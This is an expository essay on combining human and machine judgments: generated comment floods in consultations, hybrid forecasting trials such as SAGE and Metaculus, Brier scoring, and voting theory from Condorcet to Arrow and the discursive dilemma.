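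People who checked the Department for Transport's tool found that it sometimes "read too much between the lines" or mistook a respondent's attitude. The tool's results come with confidence intervals, but these measure only how much the percentages might vary with a different sample of respondents. If the model misread sarcasm as support, the intervals could be narrow and still miss the true percentages.

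### Floods of generated comments

In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission received about 25 million comments on its proposal to repeal net neutrality rules, many of them from mass campaigns. Campaigns usually give supporters a template, so software can recognise the copies. A language model can now write thousands of comments that make the same argument in different words.

A filter for near-duplicates may therefore remove the wrong comments. It would merge the comments of 10,000 real people who signed a template, but let through 10,000 generated comments that shared few phrases. Generated comments also sound authentic. In Spangher and colleagues' tests, 65–82% of the models' framings and stylistic habits matched those of a real commenter, although only 18–30% of their claims did.

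Rejecting text that seems machine-written would also exclude some people who use language models to help them write comments about their own lives. Someone who struggles with written English may need that help more than a lobbyist does. Spangher and colleagues did not measure how many real people such filters exclude.

The Incubator for AI analysed the responses from a campaign website separately rather than discarding them. In the first round of evaluation, Consult's F1 scores against two reviewers were about 0.46 and 0.42, and the reviewers scored 0.48 against each other. In the next round, with one reviewer per response, Consult scored 0.86. Officials may have improved the list of themes between the rounds, but the jump is so large that it is hard to know which figure to trust.

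Floods of generated comments do less harm if officials look for new arguments instead of counting supporters. An agency that receives ten thousand generated complaints about the price of an oxygen valve has to answer the complaint only once. It could group the comments without deleting any, keep whatever is unique in each, and check identities only where the number of supporters matters. Invented evidence would be harder to deal with. If a thousand generated comments each described a different faulty valve, officials might have to investigate many of them before they found a nurse's genuine records.

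## Hybrid forecasting: weighting people and machines by accuracy

Forecasters usually find out whether they were right, while officials who summarise a consultation may never learn what they missed. If a system gives a government a 70% chance of falling by December, anyone can check in January, and a few hundred such questions will show how good the system is. Builders who want accuracy can therefore measure it directly, whereas Community Notes has to rely on ratings of "helpful".

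Hybrid forecasting systems combine probabilities from people and machines and give more weight to those with better records. US intelligence researchers ran a large trial in 2019, when the machines were simple statistical models. By late 2026, the best AI systems were forecasting about as well as expert human forecasters, so it is no longer obvious what people add.

### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

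The Brier score is the squared gap between a forecast and the outcome:

(p − y)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

Suppose a forecaster believes that the probability is q but reports p. The score they should expect is

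q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster can't change the last term, and the first is zero only when p equals q, so honesty gives the best (lowest) expected score. A forecaster who believes 70% expects a score of 0.21 if they report 70% and 0.30 if they report 100%. Squaring the gap is essential because if the score were the plain gap between p and y, the same reports would have expected scores of 0.42 and 0.30, and exaggerating would improve the expected score.

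### How SAGE combined people and machines

The Hybrid Forecasting Competition was a programme run by IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. One of its two main contractors, the University of Southern California, led the team that built a system called SAGE. *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) describes the system. The forecasting questions covered subjects such as elections, oil prices, flu cases and battle deaths.

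For 177 of the 398 questions, SAGE showed a chart of past data, and some users also saw a machine forecast. The forecast came from ARIMA, a standard method that projects a series of numbers forward from its past values. Users could follow the forecast, adjust it or ignore it.

SAGE then combined everyone's forecasts. It kept only the newest 40% on each question and gave the older ones among these less weight. It also gave more weight to people with better records, people who updated often and in small steps, and people who wrote longer explanations with more sources and numbers. Benjamin and colleagues describe the method in words. For a yes-or-no question, we can write it roughly as follows:

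1. Weight of each person: w = s × e^(−λt), where s is their skill, t is the age of their forecast and λ sets how fast old forecasts fade.
2. Weighted average of the people: h = Σwp / Σw
3. Correction of confidence: h′ = h^a / (h^a + (1 − h)^a)
4. Combination with the machine: P = (W × h′ + m × p_machine) / (W + m), where W is the people's total weight.

On this scale, a fresh forecast from someone of average skill has a weight of 1. In SAGE's best method, m was 8 when the machine had a series of past data and 4 when a less sophisticated model made the forecast. Suppose the people's combined forecast is 80% and the machine's is 50%, with m at 8. The result is 75% if the people's total weight is 40, but 56% if it is 2. The machine therefore has most of the weight on questions that few people have answered recently.

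The formula in step 3 is a standard one, and SAGE's own may have differed in detail. When a is above 1, it pushes the forecast away from 50%, which forecasters call extremising. With h = 0.7 and a = 2, the forecast becomes

0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 0.84

If the event happens, the Brier score falls from 0.09 to 0.02. If it doesn't, the score rises from 0.49 to 0.71. The push therefore improves the average score only if events that the group puts at 70% happen more than about 77% of the time.

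Suppose two people start from even odds, find separate pieces of evidence, and each conclude 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone with both pieces of evidence would multiply the odds, 7/3 × 7/3, and arrive at 84%, which is also what a = 2 gives. If both had read the same article, 70% would be right and raising it to 84% would be a mistake. The correct value of a therefore depends on how much of their information the forecasters share, which the aggregator usually has to guess from past questions.

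SAGE also made individual forecasts less extreme before averaging them, since individuals tend to be overconfident. Its best method for combining people's forecasts also made the combined forecasts less extreme at the start of the season, and only slightly more extreme by the end. Looking back, Benjamin and colleagues thought this restraint distinguished it from their other methods.

### What the eight-month trial found

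The trial ran from April to November 2019 with 1,085 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. SAGE randomly assigned 547 of them to three groups. The other 538 made their forecasts on a separate platform without charts or machine forecasts.

To compare people who had answered different questions, the researchers rescaled the scores on each question to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with lower scores still being better.

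| Group | People | Average score | Median | Cut-off for the best quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate platform, no charts | 538 | −0.021 | −0.259 | −0.486 |
| Charts of past data | 190 | 0.051 | −0.156 | −0.472 |
| Charts and machine forecasts | 158 | 0.039 | −0.198 | −0.537 |
| Charts and adjustable machine forecasts | 199 | 0.002 | −0.196 | −0.508 |

Only skilled forecasters clearly benefited from the machine's forecasts. On questions with charts, skilled people who saw its forecast scored −0.618, which was better than the −0.545 on the separate platform. The typical SAGE user did worse than the typical user of the separate platform, whatever SAGE showed them. People rarely used the controls for adjusting the machine's forecast. The researchers conclude that forecasters need some expertise to know when to use a machine's advice.

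SAGE got a better result by combining the forecasts. Its best official method had an average Brier score of 0.3065, compared with 0.3398 for the best method on the separate platform. These scores add up the squared gaps for every possible answer, so they run from 0 to 2 and look worse than the scores above. The improvement is about an eighth of a standard deviation, or about 10%. IARPA's *Hybrid Forecasting Competition* page also gives the 10% figure.

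Only part of SAGE's 10% advantage came from the machines. Its best method used the forecasts from the separate platform as well as its own, so it drew on about twice as many people as its rival. Benjamin and colleagues traced the sources of this advantage. Applying SAGE's way of combining people's forecasts to those from the separate platform produced 31% of it. Adding SAGE's own users brought this to 97%, and adding the machine forecasts in step 4 supplied the last 3%.

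Some of SAGE's users had seen machine forecasts, which may also explain part of the improvement at the middle step. On questions for which SAGE had its strongest model, the combined forecasts of groups who could see machine forecasts scored 6% better. Mixing in the machine forecasts afterwards added another two or three percentage points. None of these gains was statistically significant on its own.

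The trial provides better evidence that machines can save labour. When the researchers deleted a random share of the human forecasts, accuracy suffered less if the machine's forecasts were included. In another simulation, they regularly dropped the worst forecasters and capped the number of forecasts on popular questions. This used 62% fewer forecasts than keeping everyone, and the average Brier score still improved from 0.397 to 0.375.

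### AI and expert forecasters in late 2026

SAGE's machines could not read the news, but systems based on language models can search for evidence, reason about events with no series of past data, and combine several models' estimates.

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI models with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. In an earlier update, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model had a Brier score of 0.101 and the superforecasters had 0.081. The institute projected that models would catch up in late 2026. In July 2026, slightly earlier than projected, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

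One weakness of ForecastBench's comparison with people is that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on the questions that newer systems answered. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that this measures improving machines against a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is fair, and the institute acknowledges the problem and planned a new round of human forecasts for the autumn.

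The other weakness is that ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price on questions taken from prediction markets. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than the price they were shown. None beat it once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. A program that copied the price would therefore have outscored most of the forecasters, so a good score on these questions may owe a lot to the traders who set the price.

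Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids both problems by having people and AI bots forecast the same questions in the same season. Its ten professional forecasters, called Pros, work separately from the bots, which cannot see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus takes the ten bots that did best on other questions, combines their forecasts and compares the result with the Pros' combined forecasts. In the table, 0 means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

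| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Wilson (2026) analysed the spring results in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, and the summer results, published on 1 December, in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. Neither 2026 difference is statistically significant. The best individuals were still human, but the number of Pros who beat every bot fell from nine in the spring to four in the summer.

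Open contests show much the same. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a bot was leading the summer Metaculus Cup on 20 August, with people second and third and bots fourth and fifth. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but had argued a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people. Alexander (2026) goes a little further in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, saying that AI now equals or beats top human performance on traditional questions. The Metaculus results support "equals" better than "beats". For most organisations the difference hardly matters, because they could never afford a team of experts for every question and can now get forecasts of similar quality from software.

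### When a weaker forecaster still helps

Averaging forecasts reduces error because people and models make different mistakes. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, give an exact version of this for the Brier score:

error of the average = average error of the members − average squared distance of the members from the average

Suppose two forecasters say 90% and 50%, and the event happens. Their scores are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13. Their average forecast is 70%, and each of them is 0.2 away from it, so we subtract 0.2 squared, or 0.04, from 0.13 to get 0.09, the score for 70%. The average forecast can never score worse than the members do on average, but it can easily score worse than the best member, who scored 0.01 here.

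Whether a weaker forecaster improves the mix depends on how far their errors overlap with the stronger one's. If the typical (root mean square) errors are e₁ for the stronger forecaster and e₂ for the weaker, and r is the correlation between their errors, the best weight for the weaker one is

(e₁² − r·e₁·e₂) / (e₁² + e₂² − 2r·e₁·e₂)

If a person's typical error is 20% larger than a machine's and the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the person should get 32% of the weight. The combined forecast will then have a squared error about 13% lower than the machine's alone. If the correlation is above 0.83, the best weight for the person is zero or less, even though they are just as skilled.

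In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) ran a venture tournament in which mixing human and model forecasts reduced accuracy. They asked people and models to predict which of 30 technology projects would raise the most money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, while fundraising was still under way. They measured how closely each predicted ranking matched the final one, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than chance.

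| Forecaster | Match with the final ranking |
|---|---|
| 346 managers combined | 0.19 |
| Best of three MBA-trained investors | 0.45 |
| Best model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.74 |
| Best investor and best model combined | 0.67 |
| Two best models combined | 0.77 |

Adding the best human investor lowered the model's score, and the gain from combining two strong models was too small to be statistically significant. The researchers tried only simple ways of combining rankings, which gave the investor as much weight as the model. Giving the investor less weight might have done less harm or even helped, but the right weight would have been hard to estimate from 30 projects.

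The result also depends on what one measures. The managers' top five projects raised 85% as much as the five that raised the most, while the best investor's top five raised only 50% as much. The managers ranked mediocre projects badly but were good at spotting the few big successes, which matters most when choosing investments. An aggregator that weighted people by overall ranking accuracy would have given more weight to the wrong people for that task.

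People seem to add more when they and the models are closer in skill. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Abels and Lenaerts, in which mixed groups of 2 to 16 outperformed both all-human and all-AI groups. The models in that study were more accurate individually, while the people were more varied. If two forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of r, averaging their forecasts lowers the squared error by a fraction (1 − r)/2, which is 12.5% if r is 0.75. The Pros and the best bots are now about equally accurate, so a mixed team should beat both unless their errors are almost identical. The spring 2026 results give some sign that the errors differ, since the Pros did better on 64% of the questions but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Metaculus could easily test this by averaging the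 two teams' forecasts on questions that have already resolved.

However, the benefit may shrink as models improve. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) finds that people's and models' errors on ForecastBench are positively correlated. Some correlation is unavoidable, because two forecasters who both correctly say 70% will miss by the same amount if the event doesn't happen. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Jeddi and colleagues which found that more accurate models agree more with human crowds.

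### Choosing which models to mix

Aitchison and colleagues, who work at the forecasting company Mantic, studied how best to divide five forecasts per question among five models. They tested all 101 allowed combinations on 113 Metaculus questions. The best one took two forecasts from a model trained specially for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 was only third-best on its own, but leaving it out lowered the score by about 1.7 points on a scale where perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, because each could largely replace the other. The researchers chose and scored the best combination on the same questions, so the exact figures are probably too favourable.

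Peng and colleagues looked for pairs of weaker models that could match the strongest one. They compared 70 forecasters in 16 overlapping groups and learned each pair's weights from half the questions. In 11 groups, at least one weaker pair matched or beat the strongest model on the other half. But only 28% of all pairs did so, and a user would have to know in advance which pair to pick. With equal weights, the share of pairs that did so fell to 6%.

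Adding more models did not help much in either study of large groups. Peng and colleagues found little benefit beyond three models. On Metaculus, the ten best bots almost matched the Pros in summer 2026, while all 274 bots together scored −12.08. Metaculus combined them with an unweighted median, so the weak bots could pull the result away from the strong bots' forecasts.

An aggregator that learns its weights from old questions may favour models that remember the answers over models that forecast well. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) tested 15 models on prediction-market questions that had already resolved. The large commercial models appeared 35.8% better than the small ones. On questions that resolved after all the models' training had ended, the advantage was only 8.9%, so much of the original gap may have come from models having seen the answers. Douven's learned weights still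 beat every individual model on the newer questions.

Models can also forecast more accurately after reading one another's reasoning. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) had groups of three models forecast 202 questions, then revise their forecasts after seeing the others' arguments. Error fell by about 4% when GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini Pro 2.5 formed a group and had the same information, but groups made up of three copies of one model did not improve.

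### When people copy the machine

Weighting by accuracy works less well if people stop thinking independently. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes AI help as a new kind of social influence, because many people privately consult the same authoritative source. A chatbot's mistake can then appear in hundreds of forecasts from people who never spoke to each other.

Suppose ten people of average skill each move halfway from their own view towards the machine's forecast, and the aggregator adds the machine with the weight of eight people, as SAGE did. The machine's nominal weight is 8/18, or 44%, but its effective weight is (5 + 8)/18, or 72%, because it also supplies half of each person's forecast. If the machine's forecast is 90% and the people privately believed 50%, the people's reported forecast is 70% and the published forecast is 79%. Extremising would make this worse by treating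 the people's agreement as separate evidence.

Weighting people by skill doesn't solve the problem, because someone who copies an accurate machine builds an excellent record and gets a large weight while adding nothing the machine didn't already supply. A person who disagrees with the machine and is slightly less accurate gets a lower weight but may add more.

Models can copy people too. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* cites a study in which showing language models the median human forecast improved their accuracy by 17–28%. This is a sensible way to improve a model's forecast, but an aggregator that later averaged that forecast with those of the same people would count their views twice.

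The best remedy is to ask people for a forecast before they see the machine's, and then let them revise it. The aggregator could use the first answers to estimate how much independent information people have, and the revised ones to see whether the machine's advice helps them. This would take people longer, and it wouldn't stop them from asking a chatbot before they start. Comparing the first answers with popular chatbots' forecasts would give a rough idea of how common that is.

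### Forecasters who hardly count

An accurate system may give most of its participants almost no weight, and SAGE's simulation did better after dropping some of them. Giving people so little influence is easier to defend when a group is forecasting oil prices than when it is deciding what to do if prices rise. But people who spend months forecasting have a claim to know what happens to their forecasts.

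At a minimum, organisers should tell forecasters before they start that their influence will depend on their record, and show them their scores and weights throughout. They should also explain why a weight is low. As the calculation above shows, a forecaster can get no weight because they are inaccurate or because they duplicate a slightly better source. An inaccurate forecaster might benefit from training, and a duplicative one from working on different questions. In SAGE's trial, half an hour of randomly assigned training substantially improved accuracy.

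A forecaster can also get a low weight through bad luck. After 99 questions in spring 2026, the top Pro averaged 25.3 points (95% confidence interval 18.9 to 31.7) and the lowest-ranked Pro averaged 18.6 (10.5 to 26.6), so the intervals overlapped. Most volunteers answer far fewer questions. An organiser who drops people early will lose some good forecasters, and will never discover the mistake unless those people can keep forecasting at zero weight and earn weight back.

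SAGE's participants received $20 for each week in which they made at least five forecasts, regardless of how much weight their forecasts were given. That seems right, since the organisers needed everyone's forecasts to find out which people to trust.

Organisers should also avoid advertising the size of a crowd that barely affects the result. If ten people have a weight of 1 and ninety have a weight of 0.01, a standard formula for the effective number of participants, (Σw)²/Σw², gives about 12. Calling the result "a forecast from 100 people" would be true but misleading unless organisers also published the effective number.

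### Questions that resolve late or never

Forecasters can be weighted by accuracy only after enough questions have resolved. SAGE's questions stayed open for only 87 days on average, but too few had resolved in the first months for the team to tell which models were good. For a question about the climate in 2060, nobody can build up a record of forecasting that far ahead before the answer is needed.

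One substitute is to use people's records on short-term questions, but someone good at predicting next month's inflation may have no special insight into the next forty years. Another is to score early forecasts against what the group believes later. This gives quick feedback, but it rewards forecasters for agreeing with what the group later believes, much as Community Notes scores raters against its own provisional verdicts.

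Other questions resolve on a technicality. If a question asks whether a company will "announce" a stock-market listing by July, forecasters could disagree about whether a memo leaked on 30 June counts. Skilled forecasters learn to predict how the organiser will rule, which improves their score without telling anyone more about the company.

### Contests that reward extreme forecasts

The Brier score rewards honesty only if people want the best expected score. A contest that pays the top scorer gives them a different aim. Suppose ten people compete for $100 on a single question, and all believe the probability is 70%. If everyone reports 70%, they share the prize and get $10 each. If one person reports 100% instead, that person has a 70% chance of winning the whole $100, which is worth $70 on average, although their expected Brier score gets worse.

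Contests with many questions reduce this temptation because a reckless forecaster will eventually be wrong, but somebody in twentieth place near the end of a season still has little to lose by gambling. SAGE paid its most accurate forecasters prizes in tiers of $200, $100 and $50, and Metaculus offered $50,000 to bot builders in spring 2026. Organisers can weaken the incentive to gamble by paying people in proportion to their scores rather than their rank, though large prizes for winners attract more entrants and publicity.

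People may also misreport because they want to change the published probability. Reporting p while believing q worsens the expected Brier score by (p − q)², so a lie of 20 percentage points adds 0.04, but one of 5 points adds only 0.0025. A trader or campaign with a good record could therefore shift many forecasts slightly with little damage to that record. Because SAGE favoured recent forecasts, a misleading forecast would also have had more influence if someone submitted it just before an important decision.

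The other signs of skill that SAGE used were easier to fake than accuracy. In 2019, a long explanation with sources and numbers usually meant somebody had done some work. A chatbot can now write one in seconds, so an aggregator that still counted length as evidence of skill would give extra weight to people who used chatbots.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lists feedback between published forecasts and the events they predict as an unsolved problem. This problem matters more as forecasts improve and officials follow them more closely.

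Suppose hospitals have a 90% chance of running out of beds if nobody expects a shortage, and every 10 points of published probability prompt enough preparation to lower that chance by 6 points. If the system publishes 90%, the chance falls to 36%, but the forecast's expected Brier score is 0.52, far worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. The only forecast that would match the resulting risk is about 56%. Publishing that would give the system a much better score but leave the hospitals with a 56% chance of running out of beds instead of 36%.

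Some forecasts can also make themselves come true. If publishing a 95% chance of a bank run would frighten depositors into withdrawing their money, and publishing a 5% chance would reassure them, either forecast could be accurate and earn the same Brier score, even though the first would ruin the bank.

A system can avoid part of this problem by publishing conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a shortage if hospitals open extra wards and the chance if they don't. These are also more useful to decision-makers. But only one of the two conditions will occur, so nobody can score the other forecast, and hospitals may open wards when they have other reasons to expect a shortage. Alexander lists conditional questions first among the remaining challenges for AI forecasting. For now, a good record on ordinary questions is only indirect evidence that a system can predict the effects of officials'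 choices.

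## Correct answers, agreement or a fair procedure: the arguments over the target

Even with a perfect forecast of how many deaths a policy would prevent, officials would still have to decide whether to adopt it and whose opinion should count. Philosophers have argued for centuries about why people should accept a group decision they disagree with. Some answer that the procedure usually gets things right, others that it gave everyone an equal say. According to a more recent view, the procedure should be one that all reasonable people can accept and should also do better than chance.

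### When larger groups are more accurate

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved the first jury theorem. Suppose an odd number of people vote on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Suppose also that each person has the same chance of being right, above 50%, and that their errors are independent. Then the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and its accuracy approaches 100%.

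If three voters are each independently right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. With 11 such voters, the majority is right 75% of the time, and with 101, 98%. But if each voter is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 is right 2% of the time.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more realistic theorem, by Dietrich and Spiekermann, which allows for misleading evidence. Suppose the evidence is good on 80% of questions, where each voter is right 70% of the time, and misleading on the rest, where each is right only 30% of the time. Each voter is then right 62% of the time overall, while a group of 101 is right about 80% of the time. A million voters would do no better, because the majority is almost always wrong when the evidence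 is misleading.

Estlund (2008), in *Democratic Authority*, imagines 1,000 people who each have a 51% chance of being right, and calls their majority "almost certain" to be right. The actual probability is about 73%, and reaching 98% would take about 10,000 people. The error doesn't hurt his argument, which is that Condorcet's jury theorem is a poor defence of democracy. Political choices often have more than two options, and people can easily do worse than chance. In a racist society, for example, most voters might be wrong about most questions involving race.

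### Authority from an equal say

Christiano argues in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* that democracy matters in itself because giving each person an equal say publicly treats people as equals. In his view, the same principle supports individual rights, so it also limits what a majority may decide. Viehoff (2014) argues in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority* that people have a related reason to obey a law when everyone had an equal say in making it, because disobeying it fails to respect that equality.

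Defenders of this view don't have to show that democracies make good decisions, which Estlund concedes is an advantage. In the ten-rater example, they could defend publishing statement A, even though C was more likely to be true, because more people backed A and nobody's vote counted extra.

Estlund's main objection is that flipping a coin is also fair. Everyone has the same chance of changing the result, which is zero, and a coin flip is much cheaper than an election. Hardly anyone would want laws decided by coin flip, so he concludes that we must expect voters' opinions to be at least somewhat intelligent.

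A defender can reply that votes, unlike coins, respond to what people want. That seems a good enough answer when a town is choosing between a park and a swimming pool. It is much weaker when a jury is deciding whether somebody committed murder, because what the jurors want should not affect the verdict.

### A procedure that people can accept and that beats chance

Estlund calls his view epistemic proceduralism ("epistemic" means concerned with knowledge). His model is the jury trial. If a jury acquits someone, the neighbours have a duty not to punish that person themselves, even if they are sure the jury was wrong. They have this duty partly because trials tend to find the truth. If courts decided cases at random, the neighbours would have much less reason to respect the verdict.

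Within limits, laws can bind people in the same way even when they are unjust. The procedure that makes them must be better than random and the most accurate of those acceptable to all "qualified" points of view. Estlund doesn't define exactly which points of view qualify. He excludes crazy or vicious views, such as the belief that one's own race should rule, but includes many that are merely mistaken. He also argues that people can be under an authority they never agreed to, if it would have been wrong to refuse had they been asked.

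This explains why he rejects rule by the knowledgeable, which he calls epistocracy. Knowing the right answer doesn't by itself give anyone the right to impose it: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Even an expert doctor usually needs the patient's consent to operate.

John Stuart Mill made a more moderate proposal to give everyone a vote and educated people extra votes. In *Why Not Epistocracy?*, Estlund accepts that education helps people govern well, but replies that the educated may also share a bias that cancels the benefit. Even a group of graduates selected to match the population by race, class and gender might be unusually prejudiced in ways that nobody could measure. Estlund doesn't claim that they are, but he thinks the suspicion is reasonable enough that people who hold it are entitled to reject the scheme.

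One reply is that hidden biases could just as easily afflict the whole electorate. Estlund can answer that equal voting does not require anyone to accept that their neighbour is wiser. *The Right to a Competent Electorate* replies instead that even if restricting the vote is unjust because some people could reasonably reject it, universal suffrage is more unjust because it subjects people to incompetent decisions.

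Forecasting systems such as SAGE avoid some of these problems. A university degree is indirect evidence of good judgment, but a forecasting record measures accuracy directly. A bias that makes people worse at forecasting should therefore already have lowered their weight. This applies only to questions similar to those in the record, since people who are good at predicting oil prices may still share a blind spot about prisons. A published forecast also doesn't force anyone to act, so it needs less justification than a law.

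### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Whichever position we accept, we still need a rule for combining opinions. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow studied rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into one ranking for the group. He asked for three things:

- The rule should work for every possible combination of rankings and always produce a complete ranking without cycles.
- If everyone ranks A above B, the group should too.
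- The group's ranking of A and B should depend only on how people rank those two, and not on what they think of C.

Arrow proved that only a dictatorship satisfies all three, meaning that the group always follows one person's preferences.

The Borda count (two points for a first place, one for a second) breaks the third condition. Suppose three people rank A, B, C throughout, while two others change their minds about C.

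| The other two voters' ranking | A's points | B's points | C's points | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, C, A | 6 | 7 | 2 | B |
| B, A, C | 8 | 7 | 0 | A |

Adding or removing an option C can change whether A or B wins, even if nobody changes their mind about A and B. One condition rules this out by requiring the group's ranking of A and B to depend only on how each person ranks those two. Conitzer and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants to combine rankings without giving a few people all the power has to relax this condition. Stanford explains that the Borda count satisfies a weaker version, which lets the result also depend on how many options each person places between A and B. This is a fairly small concession, since someone who puts C between them may have a stronger preference for one over the other. But it lets whoever decides whether C is on the list influence the result.

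### What Gibbard and Satterthwaite rule out

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that under almost any voting rule, somebody can sometimes get a better result by lying about their preferences. Their theorem covers rules that use people's rankings to pick one winner without using chance, when at least three options could win and people may hold any ranking. The only such rules that never reward lying are dictatorships.

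The table above shows how voters can gain by lying. Suppose the second row gives the two voters' honest opinions, so A wins. If both pretend to prefer C to A, we get the first row, and B, their favourite, wins. One of them acting alone could force a tie. The theorem doesn't show that lying is common or easy, and voters who don't know how others will vote may find it hard to lie successfully.

A rule can avoid the theorem's conclusion if the rankings people may hold are limited, or if the rule uses chance. For example, people choosing a speed limit may each have a favourite and like other limits less the further they are from it. In that case, choosing the median favourite gives nobody a reason to lie. Following one ballot drawn at random also gives nobody a reason to lie, but it would be unsuitable for choosing a fact-check.

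### Ratings, probabilities and statements

Arrow's theorem applies to rankings. If people instead rate each option from 0 to 10, we can compare A's and B's averages without looking at C. But averaging assumes that one person's 7 means the same as another's. If people give their favourite a 10 and their least favourite a 0, adding a terrible option C will change other ratings, and the comparison between A and B can depend on C again.

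Averaging ratings also gives people a reason to exaggerate. Conitzer and colleagues point out that the median avoids this only if people want the result to be as close as possible to their own rating. Someone who wants one note to score higher than another may still have a reason to lie.

The weaknesses of Community Notes come mainly from fake accounts and from the way X infers people's viewpoints, not from the problems these theorems describe. X decides separately whether to show each note, and with only two options, a simple majority vote gives people no reason to lie.

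For probabilities, the Brier score rewards honesty, though not enough to stop people who mainly want to change the published number.

Both theorems assume a fixed list of options. A system that writes statements can sometimes avoid a conflict by finding an option that everyone prefers to those on the list. Once it has to choose among several drafts, as the Habermas Machine does, the theorems apply again. Publishing several statements avoids picking a single winner.

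### Three consistent judges, one inconsistent majority

Majorities can also contradict themselves when they vote on several connected claims, a problem called the discursive dilemma. Conitzer and colleagues cite List and Pettit (2002) on this problem. Suppose three judges must decide whether a builder owes a customer damages. The builder owes damages only if there was a valid contract and the builder broke it.

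| | Valid contract? | Broken? | Damages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but a majority accepts each premise and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The court can vote on the premises and award damages, or vote on the conclusion and award nothing. If it reported all three majority views, its judgment would be inconsistent.

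One compromise is to choose the consistent set of answers that disagrees least with the judges, as the film-review method did with critics' opinions. Here that produces a three-way tie, because each judge's answers are equally close to the other two judges' answers.

Accuracy doesn't settle the matter either. The table shows how often the court would reach the correct verdict if each judge had a 70% chance of being right about each premise and all errors were independent.

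| What is true | Voting on the premises | Voting on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| There was a contract and the builder broke it | 61% | 49% |
| Only one premise is true | 83% | 89% |
| Neither premise is true | 95% | 98% |

Voting on the premises is better than voting on the conclusion at finding builders who owe money, but it more often wrongly finds against builders who don't. The right choice depends partly on which mistake is worse.

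In a public consultation, a summary that reports the majority view on each point could easily describe a combination of views that no respondent holds, such as more services, lower taxes and less borrowing.

Averaging probabilities causes a similar problem. Suppose two forecasters agree that two events are independent. One gives each event an 80% chance, which makes the chance of both 64%. The other gives each event 20%, which makes the chance of both 4%. The averages are 50% for each event and 34% for both, but two independent events with a 50% chance each would both happen only 25% of the time. The aggregator has to decide whether to average the forecasts for each event or the forecasts for both together.

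### Three ways to combine targets

Suppose a city is deciding whether to require care-home staff to have a flu vaccine. How many deaths this would prevent is a factual question, but whether preventing them justifies limiting the staff's freedom is a question of value.

One option is to combine the targets in a weighted sum. Suppose an AI system has written two draft statements for the city. Draft P correctly reports strong evidence that the mandate would save lives, and recommends it. Draft Q wrongly states that nobody knows whether the vaccine works, and recommends leaving the choice to staff. P scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for agreement, while Q scores 0.3 and 0.9. If both targets have a weight of one half, P wins by 0.65 to 0.60. If the weight on accuracy falls below about 0.45, Q wins. A weighted sum can therefore favour a false statement if it is popular enough. The accuracy scores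 cover only the factual part of each draft, because the city has no answer key for the recommendation.

Another option is to maximise accuracy within limits set by fairness. Estlund's theory takes this form, since he wants the most accurate procedure among those that people can accept. In the ten-rater example, each 90% accurate rater had about 11 times the weight of a 55% accurate one, and C won. If we cap the ratio at four to one, A wins by 7 points to 5, counting each weaker rater as one point. On the example's assumptions, A has about a 94% chance of being true and C more than 99%, so the cap lowers the chance of choosing a true answer by about five percentage points. Unlike a weighted sum, this approach lets the city see how much accuracy it is giving up for fairness.

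For the mandate, the city could cap any one forecaster's influence on the estimate of deaths. But it can't use accuracy to decide how many deaths would justify compulsion, because even if that question has a correct answer, nobody has a track record on it.

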